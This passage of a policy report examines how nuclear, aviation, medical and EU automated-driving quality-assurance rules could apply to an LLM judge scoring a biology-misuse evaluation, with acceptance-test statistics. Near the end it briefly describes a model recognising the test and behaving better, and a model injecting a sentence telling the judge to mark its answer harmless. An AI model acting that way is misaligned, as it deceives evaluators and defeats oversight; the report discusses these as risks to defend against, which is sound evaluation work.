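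| ISO/IEC 17025 | Voluntary unless a law or customer requires it | Defined competence and authorisation for each task | Methods, staff records, software changes and results | Systematic checks of calculations and data transfers | Assessment by an accreditation body, for laboratories that seek accreditation |

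## How far the older regimes apply to AI evaluation software

The European Code of Practice sets a much lower standard for a scorer than the nuclear rules set for a simulation code. This difference makes it useful to know whether a nuclear, aviation or medical rule already covers AI evaluation software, and what would follow if one did.

### The legal position

These rules almost certainly do not cover an ordinary AI safety evaluation today, because they apply to companies that build or run nuclear facilities, aircraft or medical devices. A company that tests whether its chatbot would help someone misuse biology does none of these things. This conclusion is an inference from the scope of the rules, not a ruling by a court or regulator.

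Whether the older regimes apply could depend on how the software is used. Suppose a reactor operator wants an AI model to prepare input decks and relies on an LLM judge to show that the model does this accurately. The judge would then support a nuclear safety analysis, and Appendix B could presumably apply to it, as it does to a commercial program that calculates pipe stresses. A company that used a judge to test an AI medical device might likewise have to show that the judge works. A Department of Energy laboratory running a biology test would be a partial exception if its contract still contained the 2024 order, which applied graded quality assurance to all software.

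Anyone not bound by the older regimes can still adopt their practices. The Department of Energy wrote in 2005 that its guide to safety software might also be useful for software that matters to health protection, security or emergency management.

### Grading a biology judge

Suppose a developer has promised to release a model only if no more than 2% of its answers to 1,000 questions about dangerous biology are harmful. An LLM judge, hosted by another company, marks each answer as harmful or harmless according to instructions that biologists wrote. It flags 15 answers (1.5%), so the developer can release the model. But if the judge raised no false alarms and caught only 60% of the harmful answers, then 25 answers (2.5%) were harmful, and releasing the model would break the promise.

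The four older grading schemes were not written for this, so the grades in the table are analogies.

| Scheme | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| DOE's guide | Level A | A failure could make a safety analysis err on the unsafe side |
| ISO 26262-8 | TCL3, or TCL2 if people recheck a random sample of answers | Without the recheck, nobody would notice the harmful answers that the judge missed |
| DO-330 | TQL-5, or TQL-4 if a good score lets the developer skip other tests | The judge checks the model but does not become part of it |
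| V&V 40, on the scale used earlier | 5, or 4 or 3 with other good evidence | The release threshold gives the score a lot of influence |

Of the four schemes, only the aviation one puts the judge at or near its most lenient level. That level is lenient because other checks are expected to find what the tool missed, so the other three are a better guide here unless the developer has another test that would find the same harmful answers.

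The Department of Energy's guidance also varies with the type of software. The judge is closest to "configurable" software, a commercial product that the user can modify in limited ways. At Level A, such software needs eight of the ten work activities in full, and the site can scale down the other two, design and configuration management. The department's example of configurable software is the program in an industrial controller, which stays the same until someone on the site changes it. A judge on another company's servers can be changed by that company, so scaling down configuration management is a bad idea.

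### The ten activities, applied to the judge

No regulator has prescribed these activities for an LLM judge, so the last column is an inference from the guide.

| Activity | What the judge would need | Who would do it | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project planning | A schedule that gets the experts' marks in before the release date | Evaluation lead | Unchanged |
| Risk management | A list of what could derail the evaluation, such as the supplier withdrawing the judge | Evaluation lead | Unchanged |
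| Configuration management | Fixed versions of the judge, its instructions, its settings and the calibration answers | Evaluation engineers | Needs changing |
| Procurement | A contract that requires notice of changes and faults | Purchasing staff, with the engineers | Needs changing |
| Requirements | A definition of a harmful answer and a minimum accuracy | Biologists, with whoever decides on release | Needs changing |
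| Design | An explanation of how the judge gets from an answer to a mark | The judge's supplier | Fails for the language model |
| Software safety | An analysis of how the judge could miss harmful answers | Engineers and biologists together | Needs changing |
| Verification and validation | Tests of the surrounding code, and a comparison with experts' marks | People who did not write the instructions | Needs changing |
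| Problem reporting | A log of wrong marks and the decisions they affected | Evaluation engineers | Unchanged |
| Training | Evidence that staff can run the judge and recognise its mistakes | The staff's managers | Unchanged |

#### Planning, problems and people

The activities that transfer unchanged mostly concern people and records. For planning, AI evaluators already have preregistration, in which a team writes, reviews and approves its experiments and a draft report before it gets access to the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers this best practice. If the developer fixes the 2% threshold and the judge's instructions at that point, nobody can quietly loosen them after seeing a score of 2.5%.

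Problem reporting may be easier for AI evaluation than for engineering. The Department of Energy wants every user to hear about a confirmed error so that they can check which safety decisions it affected. Suppose someone finds that the judge misses harmful answers in Portuguese. If the developer has kept the answers of every model it has released, it can run a corrected judge over them without testing the models again.

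The department wants training records for everyone who develops, tests, uses or evaluates Level A software of this type, and someone has to review them periodically. A manager could plant wrong marks among the judge's results and see which ones a trainee finds.

#### Saying what counts as harmful

The Department of Energy says requirements should be clear, complete and verifiable. "Flag harmful answers" is none of these. A better requirement would be to flag at least 95% of the answers that two biologists, working separately, think would give a beginner much more help than a textbook. The biologists will sometimes disagree, so the requirement also has to specify how to classify the disputed answers, for instance by having a third biologist decide or by counting them all as harmful.

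The department also says requirements should cover user access. This matters for this scorer because its calibration set contains dangerous answers.

#### A judge that someone else can change

The department's guide requires approval for any change to a baseline, but a supplier can change a hosted judge without asking the developer. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also warns that a model's output can vary even at a temperature of zero, which is supposed to remove randomness, because of technical details such as how the provider groups requests. A version number is therefore not enough to show that the developer is still using the same judge.

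The developer could avoid the problem by running a stored copy of a judge on its own computers. Otherwise, it could have the hosted judge mark 100 harmful and 100 harmless reference answers immediately before and after each evaluation. If the judge used to catch 95 of the harmful answers and now catches 60, the results should not count. A drop from 95 to 92 could easily be chance, so this check can reliably find only large changes.

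The contract should fix the judge model's version throughout the evaluation and require the supplier to report any fault. The Department of Energy suggests checking a supplier's quality by assessing it directly, accepting its own declaration, relying on a characteristic such as a large number of users, or looking for third-party certification. The number of users is almost no evidence of quality here, because hardly any of them use the model to grade answers about dangerous biology. The developer has to rely mainly on its own tests, as an engineer does when a software supplier refuses a visit.

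#### No design to read

In an ordinary program, a reviewer can trace the requirement to convert miles per hour to a particular line of code. With a language model, a reviewer can trace a requirement such as "recognise dangerous advice that looks like a school exercise" only as far as the written instructions, because no particular part of the model corresponds to it.

This is less damaging than it sounds, since sites can already skip the design activity for finished programs they buy. But they then have to rely more on testing, and tests of a language model reveal less about how it will handle untested inputs. A formula that is right for wind speeds of 2 and 4 metres per second is probably right for 3, whereas a language model used as a judge may recognise a dangerous answer but miss the same answer in different words.

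#### How the judge could miss something

The Department of Energy lists poor handling of error conditions as a possible software safety problem, and a judge can have an unusual form of it. Suppose the judge's own safety training makes it refuse to mark 12 of the 1,000 answers, and the harness records a missing mark as "harmless". The harness counts 15 harmful answers, but there could be 27, which is above the limit of 20. The answers that a judge refuses to mark are probably among the most dangerous.

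A simple repair is to have the harness count a missing mark as harmful until a biologist has read the answer. The department also recommends external monitors, which here could be a small separate program that stops the run if too many marks are missing. The engineers should look for other failures, such as the harness cutting off a long answer so that the dangerous part never reaches the judge.

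### An acceptance test with 59 answers

The code around the judge needs ordinary verification. A tester can feed it 1,000 stored marks, 20 of them "harmful", and check that it reports exactly 2%. Testing the judge itself requires comparing its marks with marks given by people.

Suppose biologists choose 59 answers that they consider harmless, and the judge marks all of them correctly. If its specificity were only 95%, the chance of this would be

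0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048,

or just under 5%. The result therefore supports a specificity of at least 95% at 95% confidence, if the 59 answers are a representative sample of the harmless answers that the judge will see. With 58 answers the chance would be 5.1%, so 59 is the smallest number that works.

The sample could be unrepresentative by accident. Fifty-nine short refusals would be an easy test because they are nearly identical. The sample should include plenty of refusals that go on to explain the danger, the kind that led to errors by the judge of the audio models.

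A program that marked every answer harmless would also pass this test, so the developer needs a second test with 59 answers that biologists consider harmful. If the judge flags all 59, the result would support a sensitivity of at least 95%. This second test matters far more in the biology case, because missed harmful answers could lead to a wrong release. False alarms can only make the model look worse, and there were at most 15 of them, because the judge flagged only 15 of the 1,000 answers.

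The number of harmful answers needed depends on how close the score is to the limit.

| Answers flagged | Sensitivity needed to keep the true number at or below 20 | Harmful answers the judge must mark without error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 5 |
| 15 | 75% | 11 |
| 19 | 95% | 59 |

The developer should still fix the size of the test before seeing the score, so it should plan for a close result. The table also applies only to the 1,000 questions themselves. If they represent a wider range of questions, there is also sampling error to account for.

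Even a judge that catches 98% of harmful answers would fail the 59-answer test about 70% of the time, because a single mistake is enough to fail. With 93 answers, the developer could allow one mistake and still support a 95% catch rate. If the judge fails and someone rewrites its instructions, the developer needs new answers for the next attempt.

Harmful answers are also hard to collect. If 2% of a model's answers are harmful, biologists would have to read about 3,000 answers to find 59 harmful ones. The developer could collect harmful answers faster from a version of the model without safeguards, but that version may answer openly where the released model would let slip only a hint. The sample should include some of those hints, even if finding them takes longer.

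### A precedent from automated driving

The closest existing model for such rules is in European car regulation. EU Regulation 2022/1426 governs the approval of automated driving systems. Manufacturers test these systems partly in simulations, so authorities have to decide whether to trust the simulations. Part 4 of Annex III sets out a "credibility assessment" for this purpose. Like AI evaluation software, the simulation presents the system with situations and helps measure how well the system handles them.

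| Subject | What the EU asks of the manufacturer | Equivalent for the biology judge |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Give reasons for its confidence in the people who validate the simulation and those who use it, and document their training | The same for the biologists and the evaluation engineers |
| Suppliers | Explain how it makes sure that outside inputs are good enough | Tests of the hosted judge |
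| Data | Describe the data used for validation and show that it covers the intended use | Calibration answers that cover the topics, languages and styles in the test |
| Versions | Store every version used for certification and trace each result to one | Possible only for a judge that the developer can store |
| Randomness | Measure the variation between runs and be able to repeat a run exactly | Easy to measure, but a hosted judge may not allow exact repetition |
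| Validation | Choose measures and thresholds, compare the simulation with reality and add a safety margin for uncertainty | A comparison with experts' marks, and a release limit stricter than 2% |

The regulation grades the simulation by the severity of possible harm and by how much the simulated results influence the driving system. Depending on the grade, a model or tool needs the full assessment, needs it only if the assessor requires it, or does not need it. The biology judge would presumably need the full assessment. The manufacturer collects the evidence in a "simulation handbook". The authority can check this evidence by reading the handbook, by running physical tests, or both.

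One sentence on the team forbids the authority to "substitute its judgment" on the staff's expertise "with that of the manufacturer". In context, this probably means that the authority must accept a manufacturer's assessment of its own staff if the manufacturer follows a good management standard, but the literal meaning is the opposite. An AI rule should not require such deference, because the faults in scorers suggest that someone outside the company should be able to question whether its staff know how to test scorers.

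#### How it has worked

The regulation dates from August 2022. The European Commission published a first interpretation at the beginning of 2024 and an addendum a year later. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) is the second addendum. All of this guidance is voluntary and meant to help authorities in different countries apply the regulation in the same way. The need for three documents suggests that the regulation was hard to apply consistently. According to Ciuffo and colleagues, the authority checks whether the manufacturer's tests cover enough situations, samples the evidence and runs some tests itself, but does not repeat all of the manufacturer's work.

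The EU also limited the damage a mistake could do by allowing no more than 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type per year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares for lifting this limit, starting with cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h. The regulation adds parking scenarios and leaves the credibility assessment unchanged. Rules for driver-assistance systems, also on EUR-Lex, now have an annex with principles for the same kind of assessment.

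The approach has lasted and spread, but that does not show it has ever caught a bad simulation. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) compares it with four other frameworks and calls it a useful baseline, but finds it "general and qualitative" and aimed more at certification than at scientific rigour. All five frameworks assess single models and do not explain how to combine the results when several models work together. AI evaluations have the same problem, since a good judge and a good harness can still produce a wrong score if the harness passes the judge only half of each answer.

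*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) adds that agreement between simulation and reality is only part of the evidence. The conclusion also depends on the choice of scenarios, the conditions nobody tested, and the "test oracle" (essentially a scorer), which is the rule that decides whether a run passed.

The biggest difference from AI misuse is that the authority can test the car on a track and then observe it in real traffic, whereas no authority can let an attacker try out a model. An authority could, however, have its own biologists grade a random sample of the stored answers, which would at least check the judge independently.

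After approval, manufacturers must report safety-critical events without delay and show every year that the vehicles perform consistently with the original assessment. These requirements would be worth copying for AI. If the biology test predicts that 1.5% of answers are harmful and a sample of similar questions from real users gives 6%, the developer knows something is wrong with the test. The comparison would still miss users who disguise their requests, and developers would have to protect users' privacy.

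### Who wants such standards

Before the European Code existed, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) wrote in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a working paper for the research organisation RAND, that there were no quality standards for evaluations of general-purpose AI. They drew partly on standards for chemicals, medical devices and IT security. They wanted evaluations to have internal and external validity, and to be reproducible and "portable", meaning that another institution can run them without much extra engineering. The Code has since adopted requirements for the first three, under the same names.

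They proposed a task force of independent researchers, within the bodies the AI Act created, to write and update the standards. They did not call for nuclear rules, and they warned that rigid standards could hold back the science and even do harm.

Microsoft wanted outside assessment to stay optional because the science was new, and it would presumably object to ten mandatory work activities for the same reason.

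### Objections about what a score can show

Biologists can validate the judge by reading the answers and deciding which are harmful, even though nobody can safely measure how much a model would help a real attacker. But a correct count of harmful answers does not measure how much harm they would enable. Paskov and colleagues give the example of Llama 3, which its developer, Meta, tested for compliance with harmful requests. The test did not account for users who remove the safeguards, which they can do cheaply by training the model further, and even a perfect judge would not have fixed that.

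Reactor engineers can't run a full-size accident either, but they can use physical laws to work out how a small test facility differs from a real plant. No comparable laws connect answers in a biology test to an attack. The critics are right about this, and quality assurance for the judge can support only the count. To connect the count to the risk of an attack, the developer needs other evidence, such as a study that compares people who use the model with people who have only internet search.

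A model may also recognise the test and behave better than usual. The rate will then be too low even with a perfect judge, and none of the ten activities would help with this. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to report when a model mentions the test, but notes that a model may recognise it without saying so, and that measuring this is an open research problem.

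The older regimes help more against a model that exploits the test, for example by adding a sentence to its answer that tells the judge to mark it harmless. Engineers can list this exploit in the software safety analysis and include such answers in the acceptance test.

Variation between runs is a weaker objection, because Monte Carlo criticality codes vary too, and engineers measure the variation and allow for it. A developer can have the judge mark each answer five times and take the majority. If the judge recognises a particular harmful answer 70% of the time, the majority will be right 84% of the time, but if it does so only 40% of the time, the majority will be right 32% of the time. Repetition therefore makes the marks more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, so the developer should use the same voting procedure in the acceptance test as in the evaluation.

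Developers may also object that the score is only one piece of evidence. V&V 40 already allows for this, but the developer in the example lost most of that allowance by promising not to release the model if it scores above 2%. The other evidence would also have to be able to reveal the judge's mistakes. A second set of questions marked by the same judge would not do that, but having biologists try to get dangerous help from the model themselves might.

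### Objections about time and effort

The NRC took six years to approve RELAP5YA, but an AI benchmark can become useless in months. If developers had to requalify everything for each new test, the test would be out of date before anyone could use it.

But the harness, the counting program and the rule for missing marks can stay in use for years, with a short retest after each change. The questions and the calibration answers have to be replaced more often. If two biologists each spend ten minutes on each of the 118 answers in the two acceptance tests, each of them needs about 20 hours. Finding the harmful answers is extra and may take much longer, but the work is closer to weeks than to six years.

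A rule that requires a certain accuracy will also last longer than one that names a benchmark. The Department of Energy's guide is more than 20 years old, and most of its activities still make sense for a technology it was not written for. Paskov and colleagues would let the task force change a standard when a test stops working.

The last worry is that paperwork will take time away from developing better tests, or make a poor test look trustworthy. The Department of Energy gave both warnings about its own rules. It wrote that a Level B program may never come into proper use if staff insist on the strictest controls, and that a good development process and good verification are not enough to make software safe.

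For the biology judge, the effort a control takes has little to do with its value. Changing how the harness treats missing marks takes a few minutes and could have changed the decision in the example, while a design description of the language model could take months and would explain almost nothing. A regulator that copied the nuclear list unchanged would demand both. It would do better to require the change to missing marks and the test on harmful answers first, and let the developer use the time saved to have biologists read more of the answers.
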